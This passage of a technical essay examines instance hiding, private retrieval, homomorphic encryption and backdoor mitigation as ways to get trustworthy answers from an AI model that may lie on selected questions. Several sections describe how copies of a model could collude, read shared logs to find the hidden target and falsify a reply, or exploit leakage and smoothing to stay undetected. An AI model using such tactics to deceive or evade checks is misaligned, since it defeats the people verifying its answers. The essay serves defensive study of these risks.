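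Their simplest scheme uses two servers. Suppose the database is the eight bits 01101001 and the user wants the fifth. The user picks a random set of positions, such as {2, 5, 7}, and sends it to one server. The user sends the other server the same set with position 5 removed, or added if it was absent. Here the second set is {2, 7}. Each server reports whether the bits at its positions add up to an even or an odd number. The first has 1 + 1 + 0, which is even, and the second has 1 + 0, which is odd. The sums differ only by the fifth bit, so that bit must be 1 because one sum is even and the other is odd. Each server sees a uniformly random set, but the two sets together reveal which position the user wanted.

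With a single server and no limit on its computing power, the user can do essentially no better than download the whole database. The simple scheme doesn't save any communication either, because describing a random set takes as many bits as the database contains. Chor and colleagues also give a two-server version whose communication grows only with the cube root of the database's size.

Schemes with more servers also use the random line. *Improved PIR Schemes using Matching Vectors and Derivatives* (Ghasemi, Kopparty and Sudan, 2024) describes an early scheme that stores the database as values of a polynomial. The user draws a random line through the point that holds the entry they want and asks each server for the polynomial's value at a different point on the line. With three servers, the communication grows with the square root of the database's size. The paper's own three-server scheme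 needs far less communication, which grows more slowly than any fixed power of the size.

A boolean function can be treated as a database that lists its answer for every possible input, but for n-bit inputs the list has 2ⁿ entries. Chor and colleagues point out that private retrieval assumes a database of manageable size, whereas instance hiding has to work when the list is too long to write out. Even the messages in the scheme of Ghasemi and colleagues would grow faster than any power of n. Private retrieval is therefore a good way to look up an answer already stored, but not an efficient way to put a new question to two or three AI models.

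### What if the oracles lie?

Querying a few extra oracles makes it possible to correct a few false replies. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Capacity-Achieving Private Information Retrieval with Adversarial Servers* (2025) describes the usual approach of adding 2B servers to correct for B that reply wrongly. In the AND example, querying two more points on the line would give the replies 3, 0, 6, 0, 3. If the second oracle's reply is 5 instead of 0, only one quadratic fits four of the five replies, and it gives the correct answer at t = 0.

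This fails if the oracles coordinate their lies, which they can do without knowing the target. Suppose they agree to treat AND(1, 1) as 0. The false function is then 0 for every pair of bits, so its polynomial is 0. If every oracle always replies 0, the querier gets the wrong answer for (1, 1) and the right answer for the other three targets. Private retrieval has the same weakness, because it will return a false entry if every server stored that entry in advance.

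But a lie about one input now causes errors on a large share of the hidden queries. The true product is nonzero at 36 of the 49 points, so an oracle that always replies 0 is wrong on 73% of random queries. For a function of 800 bits, with arithmetic modulo 809, changing the answer to one input changes the polynomial at about 37% of points. A tester who knew the true values at a few random points would almost certainly notice the lie. Testing only ordinary inputs could still miss it, because it might affect very few of them.

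If nobody can supply the true values, the querier can ask for proofs. Beaver and colleagues use 2(n + 1) provers for this, so AND would take six. The querier sends each point on the line to two provers. One replies with a value, and both must then prove that it is the true polynomial's value at that point. For (4, 6), the true value is 3, so if the two agreed to reply 0, their proof would almost certainly fail. Once all the proofs succeed, the querier interpolates as before.

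The proofs work because the querier can check one prover's statements against those of another that can't hear the first, much like cross-examination in some AI debate protocols. The provers have to stay apart because two that received the same point could otherwise coordinate a false proof, and two that received different points could work out the target.

Several oracles can handle fewer functions when the user does not trust them to answer correctly. *Instance-Hiding Proof Systems* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1993) shows that a function has an instance-hiding proof with several provers exactly when it belongs to the class FNEXP. Roughly, these are the functions whose values a computer could verify in exponential time given a suitable proof. The class is enormous, but it covers only questions with a precise mathematical definition. Many questions for an AI depend on something outside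 the computation, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) notes that efficient verification is impossible for such computations in general, so existing methods rely on further assumptions.

### Can copies of one AI model serve as separate oracles?

The line scheme works even if the oracles are identical. Copies of a model with the same weights are like oracles that agreed on all their plans beforehand, which the scheme allows. A single model can even serve as every oracle if each query goes to a fresh session that has no access to the others. But no copy can see more than one query from the same run until all the replies are in.

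Putting all the queries in one conversation would break this condition, as would a memory feature that carries notes between sessions or a log that the copies can read. Suppose the three AND queries go out one after another, and the third copy finds a record of the first query. It has (3, 2) and can see (4, 6), which is enough to work out that the target is (1, 1) and the true answer is 1. If it replies 5 instead of 6 while the other two copies answer honestly, the querier calculates 3·3 − 3·0 + 5 = 14, which is 0 modulo 7, and gets the wrong answer.

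The querier can reduce this risk by sending all the queries at once and accepting no revised replies. The company that hosts the model may still see every query and reconstruct the target. This is a problem if the target is confidential, but it helps the model lie only if the information reaches a copy that hasn't answered yet. The querier must also keep its random direction secret from the model. If it asks another copy to write and run the script that prepares the queries, that copy will see the target and may be able to pass it on.

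If some communication between copies seems likely, the querier can use curves instead of lines. *A Unified Framework for Constructing Information-Theoretic Private Information Retrieval* (2025) calls a retrieval scheme t-private if no t servers can together learn anything about which entry the user wants. *The Capacity of Private Information Retrieval from Coded Storage Systems* (2026) gives an example with seven servers that stays private if any two collude. But such schemes tolerate only a fixed number of colluding servers, and a shared log could expose every query to every copy.

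Chor and colleagues argue that commercial servers have a good reason not to collude, because getting caught would damage their business as badly as fraud would damage a bank. They advise users not to rely on this if the users have more to lose than the servers. A company worried about its payment system may well be in that position. It also has less reason to expect copies of a model it already suspects of lying not to collude, so it would itself have to keep the copies separated.

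Later training can connect sessions that were originally separate. If the company sends one query in January and another in March, and the developer trains the model on the January transcripts in between, the March copy's weights may contain information about the earlier query. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that language models can infer a hidden value from hints scattered across their training data. Inferring a target from old queries may be harder, especially if the transcripts don't show which queries belong together. The company can avoid the risk by finishing each run before the developer trains on transcripts from that run.

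Training can't change replies the company has already received. If it later asks about the same target using a new random direction, the new queries will still look random, even to a model that has learned the target. But that model would know which answer to falsify, and every copy could use the same false polynomial from the start.

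## Which questions cannot be hidden, and does encryption get round the limit?

Separated oracles can hide the target of any boolean function. A querier who can't keep its oracles apart has in effect only one, and Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian proved that one oracle can do much less. Aaronson and colleagues restate their theorem for a yes-or-no function f:

If f has a one-oracle scheme that leaks at most the length of the target, then f is in NP/poly ∩ coNP/poly.

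NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes-instance has a short proof, called a witness, that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is 3-SAT, which asks whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that they meet every condition in a list, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Any setting that meets them all is a witness. In coNP, the no-instances have witnesses instead. The suffix "/poly" means the checker also receives a trusted advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the instance. A problem in NP/poly ∩ coNP/poly therefore has short proofs for both its yes-instances and its no-instances, given the right advice for each length.

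### One conversation that fits every target

The proof reuses a single conversation. In the discrete-logarithm scheme modulo 23, the querier who wanted the logarithm of 8 sent 19 and received 15. Suppose a checker is given this pair as advice and must decide whether the logarithm of 8 is divisible by 3. The witness is the secret number, 9. The checker confirms that 8 × 5⁹ ≡ 19 (mod 23), then subtracts 9 from 15 to get 6, which is divisible by 3.

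The same advice works for every other target. For 10, the witness is 12 because 10 × 5¹² = 19, so the logarithm is 15 − 12 = 3. For 3, the witness is 21, so the logarithm is 15 − 21 = −6, which is 16 modulo 22. Since 16 isn't divisible by 3, this witness proves that the answer is no.

Perfect hiding guarantees that such a witness exists. If no secret number turned some target into 19, an oracle that received 19 could rule that target out, and the scheme would leak more than the length. Discrete logarithms don't need this argument, because the logarithm itself is a witness, but the argument works for any function that has a perfect hiding scheme. In general, the advice is one sample transcript, and the witness is a key that makes the target fit it. The checker runs the querier's algorithms, which take polynomial time by definition.

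If the scheme sometimes gives wrong answers, a single matching key isn't convincing, because whoever supplies it could choose one that gives a wrong answer. The proof must show that most matching keys lead to the same answer. That takes more work, but the conclusion is the same.

The oracle contributes only the replies in the sample transcript, so the argument holds however powerful the oracle is. A more capable AI wouldn't let a one-oracle scheme handle any more problems.

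### What the limit excludes

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If an NP-hard problem such as 3-SAT had a one-oracle scheme, then every 3-SAT list with no solution would have a short proof that it has none, given the right advice. Aaronson and colleagues cite Yap's result that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level.

The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how many times they alternate between "there is" and "for every". "Is there an attack that gets past this firewall?" belongs to the first level. "Is there a firewall setting that stops every attack?" belongs to the second, and each further alternation adds a level. A collapse at the third level would mean that problems with 100 alternations were no harder than problems with three. Complexity theorists think a collapse is unlikely, but nobody has disproved it, so NP-hard problems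 are excluded only on the assumption that it doesn't happen.

A precise version of the company's question falls under this limit. "Is there a message of at most 1,000 bits that makes this program approve a payment within a million steps?" is an instance of an NP-complete problem, meaning one that is both NP-hard and in NP. The company can check a yes by running the program on the message, so it only has to worry about a false no.

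Breaking an NP-hard problem into many problems that can be hidden wouldn't get round the limit. Aaronson and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time querier who can get answers to any problem in NP/poly ∩ coNP/poly still can't solve anything outside that class. The permanent is at least as hard as everything in NP, so the limit applies to it too. Its random self-reduction doesn't contradict this, because it needs several oracles.

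Quantum communication lets a client hide somewhat more. A client who can prepare single quantum bits can hide any polynomial-time quantum computation from a quantum server, which a fully classical client probably can't do. But Aaronson and colleagues show that if the one quantum message depends only on the length of the target, hiding NP-hard functions would still imply something very close to a collapse of the polynomial hierarchy.

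The theorem is less informative about problems that a real AI model can solve efficiently. If a model could solve every instance of a problem in polynomial time, the problem would be inside the class, so the theorem would neither rule out a hiding scheme nor provide one. In theory the querier, which also has polynomial time, could then compute the answer alone, but that is little help to a company without the model's hardware or weights.

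### Would nearly perfect hiding be easier?

The argument from a sample transcript requires perfect hiding, because if a scheme has even a small hiding error η, some targets may have no key that fits the saved query. This left open the possibility that NP-hard problems could be hidden almost perfectly.

Mu and Vasudevan closed most of this gap in 2024 for instance-hiding proofs, in which the oracle must also convince the querier. They showed that any problem with such a proof is still in NP/poly ∩ coNP/poly if the hiding error is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. Their conference slides extend the result to any error below 1/32. At that level, a prover's chance of lying could differ between two targets by up to six percentage points. NP-hard problems cannot have even this weak form of hiding unless the hierarchy collapses.

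They also found that hiding a hard problem would produce a one-way function, one of the basic ingredients of cryptography. In the discrete-logarithm scheme, this function takes a target and a secret number and returns the target and the query, so that (8, 9) becomes (8, 19). Someone who could efficiently run it backwards could forge the conversation "query 19, reply 15" without an oracle, work back from 8 and 19 to the secret number 9, and compute the answer, 6. This is the same argument as for the sample transcript, except that the person finds the secret number instead of receiving it as a witness. If the original problem is hard, the function must therefore be hard to run backwards.

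The exact result depends on the type of proof:

- If a program can forge the honest prover's side of the conversation in polynomial time, as it can for discrete logarithms, the problem only has to be hard in the worst case, and one-way functions exist.
- If the forger may need unlimited time, the problem has to be hard on average and the proof has to use a constant number of rounds. The resulting functions are hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, but perhaps not at all of them.

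An earlier version of the paper claimed the second result for any number of rounds and for ordinary one-way functions. Mu and Vasudevan narrowed the claim in November 2024.

One-way functions are enough to build private-key encryption, so if a querier can hide a hard problem from a single oracle in one of these ways, such encryption must also be possible. If a problem has an instance-hiding proof, so does any efficiently computable function of its answers on several targets. For example, a querier could find out whether most of 100 numbers have logarithms divisible by 3 without revealing any of the numbers.

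### Sending several disguised queries

A querier could instead use a random self-reduction to generate several queries and send them to separate copies of the model. In *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, Feigenbaum and Fortnow consider reductions that choose all their queries before seeing any answers, where each query's distribution depends only on the target's length. They prove that no NP-complete problem has such a reduction to itself unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses at the third level.

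Their proof shows how such a reduction would give short proofs that an answer is no. Suppose the reduction turns each target into ten queries, and in each of the ten positions the right answer is yes 30% of the time. The checker receives this percentage as advice. It runs the reduction 1,000 times with fresh randomness and sends all 10,000 queries to a prover, which must supply a witness for every yes. The prover can't fake a yes, so it can lie only by answering no when the right answer is yes.

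To pass off a yes-instance as a no-instance, the prover has to give at least one false no in each of the 1,000 runs. That makes at least 1,000 false noes spread over ten positions, so at least one position has 100 or more. The checker expects about 300 yeses in that position, give or take about 15, so it can easily notice a shortfall of 100 even though it can't tell which noes are false.

This doesn't contradict the multi-oracle schemes, because their oracles evaluate a polynomial, which may be far harder than solving the original problem. Here each query must be another instance of the same NP-complete problem.

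Feigenbaum and Fortnow show that some problems believed to be much harder than NP-complete ones have random self-reductions, so hardness alone isn't the obstacle. These include the complete problems for PSPACE (what a computer can solve with polynomial memory) and EXPTIME (what it can solve in exponential time). Both classes are large enough to contain the polynomials that the reduction needs, so the querier can translate each point on a random line back into an instance of the original problem. An oracle for such a problem could therefore answer disguised queries about it, provided that its copies didn't communicate.

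### Correcting a model that is nearly always right

The company needs a way to get a right answer on the question it cares about from a model that is right on most questions, and hiding the target is only a means to that. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005) study this problem directly in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, without requiring the queries to hide anything.

Suppose an oracle answers a fraction 1 − δ of the instances of some NP problem correctly, and the errors can be anywhere. To guard against an oracle that lies selectively, the querier wants a worst-case to average-case reduction, a method that still recovers the right answer to every target with high probability. Bogdanov and Trevisan prove that no NP-complete problem has such a reduction that chooses all its queries in advance, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The result holds even when δ shrinks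 like one over a polynomial in the length of the target, and for any efficiently samplable distribution of instances.

Part of the proof explains why a reliable method has to spread out its queries. If δ is 1%, a liar may answer up to 1% of instances wrongly, with all instances weighted equally. For a method that makes ten queries about each target, a query is heavy if the method is more than 1,000 times as likely to send it as a uniform draw would be to pick it. At most 1% of instances can be heavy for a given target, so a liar could answer all of them wrongly and stay within its error allowance. A method that works against every such liar must therefore still work if the querier never sends its heavy queries and assumes the answer to each is no.

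The remaining queries are fairly spread out, but the share of them whose answer is yes may now depend on the target, so the checker can't receive that share as advice. Instead, the checker estimates it by hiding one real query in a long list of random instances and asking the prover about all of them. Since the prover can't easily pick out the real query, it can't lie about that query without also lying about many of the others. The checker needs additional techniques to identify the heavy queries, because nobody can compute their exact probabilities efficiently.

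Bogdanov and Trevisan also conclude that this kind of reduction can't base one-way functions on the hardness of an NP-complete problem, again unless the hierarchy collapses. Basing them on such a problem would have been attractive for cryptography, since breaking the encryption would have been as hard as solving every instance of 3-SAT.

The exception is a method that sends its queries one at a time and chooses each based on the earlier replies. Feigenbaum and Fortnow could extend their result for random self-reductions only to about log n rounds of such adaptive queries, because a false reply changes the later queries, and the changed queries may have enough extra yeses to bring the total back to the expected count. In their analysis, the number of runs a prover can spoil without being noticed roughly doubles with each round. They left open whether the result holds for longer exchanges.

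Bogdanov and Trevisan point to some adaptive reductions of this kind for lattice problems, which cryptographers use to build public-key encryption. But those reductions start from problems that have witnesses for both yes and no answers, and such problems are unlikely to be NP-hard. These theorems therefore don't rule out a long adaptive interrogation of the model by the company, but they don't provide a method for it either.

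### Did the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis change this?

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Aaronson (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time. Both algorithms are still much slower than polynomial time.

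The limits on hiding assume that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, not that the hypothesis is true, and a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't make the hierarchy collapse. OpenAI's algorithm also has no practical effect for now. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers any input a computer could store.

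The refutation affects one proposed line of research. Aaronson and colleagues had shown that a classical client who could hide a task called BosonSampling, which simulates photons passing through an optical network, would also make the permanent somewhat easier to compute. They asked whether a sharper version of this result could contradict the strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would have been evidence against such schemes. The strong form has now been refuted too, so contradicting it would no longer be evidence against them.

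### Computing on an encrypted question

The theorem of Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian applies to hiding from an oracle with unlimited computing power. A querier that only needs to hide from anyone with realistic computing power can use fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it can't read. Craig Gentry produced the first such scheme in 2009.

In a toy version, the querier's secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the querier adds to it a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 4 + 707 = 712, and another is 1 + 6 + 505 = 512. To decrypt, the querier divides by 101 and checks the remainder, which is odd for 1 and even for 0.

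To compute the AND of the two bits, the server multiplies the numbers it has received and gets 364,544. The querier divides this by 101, finds a remainder of 35, and reads the answer as 1. The server has computed AND(1, 1) without learning either bit.

The remainders grow with each multiplication. If the server multiplied by 712 once more, the remainder would be 35 × 5 = 175, which wraps round to 74. Because 74 is even, the querier would read 0 when the right answer is 1. Practical schemes use far larger numbers and a step called bootstrapping, which refreshes an encrypted value so the server can keep computing.

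Someone with unlimited time could break the encryption by trying every key. Aaronson and colleagues note that all known fully homomorphic schemes avoid the theorem by relying on assumptions about what an attacker can feasibly compute. In return, the schemes work for any computation that a server can carry out with a polynomial-size circuit, including running a language model on an encrypted prompt.

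Running a language model on encrypted text is slow but getting faster. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama-3-8B, a small language model with eight billion parameters, on 128 encrypted tokens, or roughly 100 words. Processing the prompt took 94.5 seconds on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, the same step takes a small fraction of a second. For BERT-Base, an older and much smaller model, *TurboFHE* took 24.6 seconds on a single A100 processor, down from the 602 seconds reported for an earlier system.

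These times for Llama cover only reading the prompt, so a long answer would take considerably more computation. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, was tested on models no larger than Llama-3-8B, and the leading models are much bigger. Still, a company with one important yes-or-no question could easily wait a minute and a half, and the wait would be worthwhile if encryption made the answer trustworthy.

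### The lie survives decryption

Let f(x) be the true answer to the target question and M(x) the answer the model's weights produce. Enc encrypts the question, Eval runs the model on the encrypted question, and Dec decrypts the result.

1. Dec(Eval(M, Enc(x))) = M(x).
2. If x is in the model's error set, M(x) ≠ f(x).
3. The decrypted answer is therefore the false one.

The first line is simply what it means for homomorphic encryption to work. The querier gets back what the model would have answered if it had received the question in plain text. Any internal signal that marks x as the question to lie about is still there during the computation, in encrypted form, and has the same effect on the answer. (The systems for language models use approximate arithmetic, so the match isn't exact, but a good approximation to a false answer is still false.)

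The toy scheme can reproduce this. Suppose the querier wants the OR of two bits, and the server adds the encrypted numbers instead of computing OR properly. The sum decrypts to the right answer unless both bits are 1. In that case, the server adds 712 and 512 to get 1,224, which leaves a remainder of 12, so the querier reads 0 instead of 1. The server gives a wrong answer on exactly one of the four possible inputs without identifying which input it has.

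In the discrete-logarithm scheme, the oracle computes its answer for 19, a different instance from the target, 8, so a rule to lie about 8 has no effect. Homomorphic encryption changes only how the server represents the input. It hides the question from the machine's operator, but the function still acts on the original question, so a rule to lie about 8 would still apply.

A dishonest operator can exploit this even though it can't read the question. It could choose to run a version of the model with a rule to call a certain supplier's software safe. Encryption stops the operator from reading the question before deciding what to do. To be sure that the operator ran the right model, the querier would need a separate proof, which would not show whether that model was honest.

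Encryption can still support a scheme that hides the target in some other way. In the line scheme, for example, the querier could help keep the queries separate by encrypting each one under a new key. A copy of the model that found a log of earlier queries then couldn't read it.

Hiding the target from the model itself by computational means is a different problem. Mu and Vasudevan ask what instance-hiding proofs could achieve if they only had to hide the target from a prover with limited computing power, and under what assumptions they would extend to all of NP. They say even the right definition is unclear.

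Homomorphic encryption would help if the AI took the operator's place. The company could write a program for f, encrypt x, and have the AI carry out the program's steps on the encrypted values. The AI would see only encrypted data, so it couldn't single out x for a false answer, although the company would still have to check that the AI had followed the steps. But the company would need a program for f that it trusted, and the only program it has for judging whether the supplier's software is safe is the model.

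## How much protection does a hidden query give, and what does a leak cost?

Sending other queries in place of the target query can protect the answer from a lie in the model's weights, which encryption cannot do. The amount of protection can be found with a short calculation.

### The chance of hitting a false answer

Suppose a scheme sends k queries, and each of them, taken alone, has the same distribution D whatever the target is. Each query then lands in the error set with probability ε, the average error on D. The probability that at least one of the k queries lands there can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities:

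P(at least one query in the error set) ≤ kε.

If no query is in the error set, every reply is true and the scheme recovers the true answer. The querier therefore gets a wrong answer about any target with probability at most kε. With ten queries and an average error of 1 in 10,000, that probability is at most 1 in 1,000. If the company instead asked openly about the supplier's software, and the model had chosen to lie about that question, the answer would be wrong every time.

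The bound doesn't require the queries to be independent of one another, which matters because they have to fit together to give the answer. It holds however the error set came about, even if a liar places its false answers with full knowledge of the scheme, as long as the reply to each query depends on that query alone. It doesn't cover a copy of the model that sees two queries from the same run, or a model that can tell real use from tests.

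Researchers who study error-correcting codes use the same argument. A locally decodable code stores a message as a longer string, so that a reader can recover any symbol from a few positions even if an adversary has corrupted part of the string. The string corresponds to the oracle's full table of answers, and the corrupted positions correspond to the error set. *Relaxed vs. Full Local Decodability with Few Queries* (2025) explains that a decoder that reads no corrupted position reads the same symbols it would from an undamaged string, so it must answer correctly. But the decoder has to spread its queries fairly evenly. Otherwise, as *Locally Decodable Quantum Codes* (2008) points out, an adversary could corrupt the part that the decoder reads most.

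### What a leak costs

Now suppose that the queries do depend somewhat on the target. The leakage λ is the smallest number for which, for every target x and every query q,

P(query = q | target = x) ≤ 2^λ · D(q).

One bit of leakage means that a target can make some query up to twice as likely as it is under D, and five bits mean up to 32 times as likely. Adding up this inequality over the error set shows that each query lands there with probability at most 2^λ·ε. The bound for k queries becomes

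P(wrong answer) ≤ k · 2^λ · ε.

Every extra bit doubles it. With ten queries and ε = 1/10,000:

| Leakage per query | Factor | Chance of a wrong answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 bit | 2 | 0.002 |
| 3 bits | 8 | 0.008 |
| 5 bits | 32 | 0.032 |
| 7 bits | 128 | 0.128 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | no guarantee |

At 10 bits the formula gives a limit of 1.024, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Ten bits is not much information; a query leaks about that much if it reveals which of 1,000 equally common topics the target belongs to.

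A lying model can exploit the leak by concentrating its false answers on one topic. Suppose one hidden query in 1,024 is about suppliers' software, and a target about suppliers' software always produces ten queries on that topic. If the model can give false answers to at most 1 in 10,000 of all queries and uses them all on this topic, about 10% of its answers there are false. If the target's ten queries are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one gets a false answer is about 66%.

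Coding theorists measure this leakage under the name "smoothness". The survey *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* defines a smooth decoder as one that reads each of the n positions with probability at most c/n. Here c corresponds to 2^λ, so a perfectly smooth decoder, with c = 1, leaks nothing.

If the bound is below one half, the querier can improve it by repeating the scheme with fresh randomness and taking the majority answer. At five bits of leakage, three runs reduce the chance of a wrong answer from 3.2% to about 0.3%, and five runs reduce it to about 0.03%. This works only if the error set stays the same and no copy of the model can connect the runs. It also doesn't help if the scheme leaks so much that most runs give the wrong answer.

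When one copy sees several queries, λ has to cover all of them together, because small leaks can add up. Ten queries that each leak half a bit can jointly leak five bits.

Because λ measures the worst case, it can make a scheme look worse than it is. For example, a scheme might hide each query perfectly, except that once in 1,000 times it sends the target itself. Its λ is very large, because a question is far more likely to be sent when it is the target, but the leak is too rare to do much harm. For leaks like this, the querier can use the statistical distance η between a query's distribution and D, which limits the chance of a wrong answer to at most k(ε + η). With η = 0.001 and the same k and ε as before, this bound is 0.011.

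### Which error rate counts

The ε in these formulas is the share of hidden queries that the model answers wrongly, which may differ greatly from its error rate on ordinary questions. In the line scheme for AND, for instance, a model could answer all four ordinary inputs correctly and most of the 49 possible queries wrongly. The company's record of 9,999 true answers in 10,000 would therefore be no evidence of a low ε in a scheme whose queries look unlike the company's usual questions.

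Discrete logarithms are an unusually easy case, because the querier can make random instances whose answers it already knows, and these have exactly the same distribution as its real queries.

If the test questions have a different distribution from the hidden queries, the mismatch raises the error bound as much as a leak of the same size. Suppose some queries are up to 2^μ times as common among the hidden queries as among the test questions. The error rate on hidden queries may then be up to 2^μ times the measured rate, and the bound becomes k·2^(λ+μ)·ε. Five bits of mismatch plus five bits of leakage raise the bound as much as ten bits of leakage. If the hidden queries include a kind of question that the tests never include, the tests give no guarantee.

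### Removing planted errors without finding them

Goldwasser and colleagues use this idea to build a theory of defence for a buyer who gets a model from an untrusted supplier. They define a backdoor broadly, as any procedure by which an attacker adversarially picks one of the many functions with low average error. This definition covers any AI that lies on selected questions but keeps its average error low.

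Their definition of security compares the cleaned-up answers with those of a "canonical" model that the supplier had no part in choosing, such as the one the buyer would have got by training a model honestly. A cleaning procedure, which they call a mitigator, is secure if its output is essentially the same as the canonical model's for every low-error function the supplier might deliver. They compare the procedure to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

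"Essentially the same" can mean that the statistical distance between the two outputs is negligible. For numerical predictions, it can also mean, less strictly, that the answer at every input is within some margin δ of the canonical answer, except with negligible probability.

Neither version guarantees a correct answer to a particular question, because the canonical model can be wrong too. The company might still hear that the supplier's software is safe when it isn't, but only through an error that nobody aimed at that question.

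The procedure works only if the supplied model has low average error, which the buyer can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The true answers must also follow a suitable pattern, such as a linear function. The buyer generally has to assume this, but the assumption doesn't depend on the supplier being honest. The procedure must also take less work than training a new model, or the buyer could just replace the suspect one.

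### Reaching the target from two random points

In the linear case, each input is a point in a convex region of n-dimensional space, meaning that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. Ordinary inputs are uniformly distributed over the region, and the true answers lie close to a linear function h. The buyer wants the answer at a point x* that the attacker may have chosen.

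With integers modulo a prime, the querier could ask about a random u and about x* − u, then add the replies. That fails here. Although u is uniformly distributed, x* − u is not, and it may even fall outside the region. An attacker who knows x* could corrupt the model where x* − u tends to land. Goldwasser and colleagues use two points on a line through x* instead:

1. Draw a point x uniformly from the region.
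2. Draw the line from x* through x to the region's boundary, and call its length t.
3. Pick a second point x′ on this line, at a distance r′ from x* drawn with probability density n·r^(n−1)/tⁿ at distance r.
4. Ask the model about x and x′, and extend the straight line through the two replies back to x*.
5. Repeat many times, discard the pairs that are too close together, and take the median of the remaining estimates.

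The density in step 3 hides the target. Making every point on the line equally likely would be simpler but would give x* away. If the region is a ball with x* at its centre, half of the second points would fall within half the radius, which contains only 1/2ⁿ of the volume. In ten dimensions that is less than a thousandth. An attacker could fill this inner ball with false answers and corrupt half of the second points while barely raising the average error. With the correct density, x′ is uniformly distributed over the whole region, just as x is. Neither query leaks anything by itself, and the probability that at least one lands in the error set is at most 2ε.

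If x is at distance r from x*, the estimate is

h(x*) = (r′·h(x) − r·h(x′)) / (r′ − r).

Suppose the true answer is 50 at x* and rises by 10 for each unit of distance along the line. At distances 0.9 and 0.95 the true replies are 59 and 59.5, and the formula gives 50. If the model instead replies 59.1 and 59.4, the formula gives 53.7. Errors of 0.1 in the replies produce an error of 3.7 in the result because the two points are close together and far from x*.

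This is normal in high dimensions, since nearly all of a ball's volume is near its surface. The error grows roughly in proportion to n. For the answer to be within δ of the canonical one, the model has to be within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs. With 100 dimensions, it must be 2,000 times as accurate on ordinary inputs as the buyer needs it to be at x*. However, the number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the method uses no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number that grows with n.

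The attacker can still decide where in the margin the answer falls. Goldwasser and colleagues give a refined method to prevent a systematic push in one direction, assuming that any noise in the true answers is harmless. The buyer compares the model's replies with labelled examples, estimates the bias and subtracts it. The buyer then groups the estimates into batches and averages the medians of the batches. The more usual method, taking the median of the batch averages, could fail because a single extreme value can ruin an average, and if a third of the estimates are corrupt, a batch of two contains at least one of them 5/9 of the time. The refined method has no bias at any x*, and its error grows by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n.

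### Polynomials and combinations of bits

For a polynomial of degree d, the buyer draws d + 1 points on a line through x*, each uniformly distributed on its own, and interpolates as in the scheme with several oracles. The proof applies the kε bound almost directly to show that the chance that any of the d + 1 replies is badly off is at most (d + 1)·2ε. The factor of 2 appears because both the model and the polynomial can differ from the true labels. If ε is below 1/(20d), this chance is at most 1/5, and taking the median over many repetitions makes the remaining chance of error small.

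The growth of small errors is a much bigger problem. In a finite field, a reply is either right or wrong, and right replies give exactly the right answer. With real numbers, every reply may be slightly off, and under the proof's bound these errors can grow by a factor of up to 4·(80nd²)^d. By that bound, for a quadratic in ten variables, the model's replies would have to be about 41 million times as accurate as the answer the buyer wants.

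A better method couldn't avoid this kind of growth entirely. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the constant 0 with the polynomial (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the centre of a ball. If d = 4 and n = 100, the polynomial is 1 at the centre but below 0.01 on more than 99% of the ball. A model that always answers 0 therefore approximates both functions well, and a buyer who can only query this model can't tell whether the right answer at the centre is 0 or 1.

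The strict version of security is possible for a different class of functions, called τ-heavy functions. Their inputs are strings of bits written as +1 and −1. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. If −1 stands for "true", for example, AND is ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂. A function is τ-heavy if each weight is either zero or at least τ in size, so AND is 0.5-heavy. Shallow decision trees are also heavy, with a τ that depends on their depth.

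Here the buyer uses the suspect model only to find out which parities matter. The standard Goldreich-Levin algorithm queries the model and lists the parities with large weights. These queries don't depend on any target, so they can't leak one. The buyer then estimates the weights from trusted labelled examples. Suppose τ = 0.3 and the model and the closest heavy function each have a mean squared error of at most 0.0025. Then each weight in the model is within 0.1 of its value in the heavy function, so parities that belong on the list have weights of at least 0.2 and all others have weights of at most 0.1. The list is therefore the same, with very high probability, whatever the supplier did.

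This procedure returns a whole clean model rather than a single answer. It runs in polynomial time for functions in which every parity involves at most log n bits. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn all such functions from random examples alone.

### Why asking nearby questions fails

Randomized smoothing also queries a model many times, at random points near x*, and returns the most common answer. It works well against adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to fool an honest model. The model is usually right about most points near such an input, so the most common answer is usually correct.

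But a dishonest model can be wrong about the entire neighbourhood, as with the tax authority's whitelist. In a 100-dimensional ball, the points within a tenth of the radius from the centre make up 10^(−100) of the volume. A model that gives false answers throughout this region loses no measurable average accuracy, and every smoothed query about the centre lands in it. Each query is up to 10^100 times as likely as under a uniform distribution, so the leakage λ is about 332 bits. Paraphrasing an English question also produces a nearby query, so it may have the same weakness.

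According to Goldwasser and colleagues, an attacker can defeat smoothing by poisoning the data that an honest training algorithm learns from, without controlling the algorithm itself.

### When chance picks the trigger

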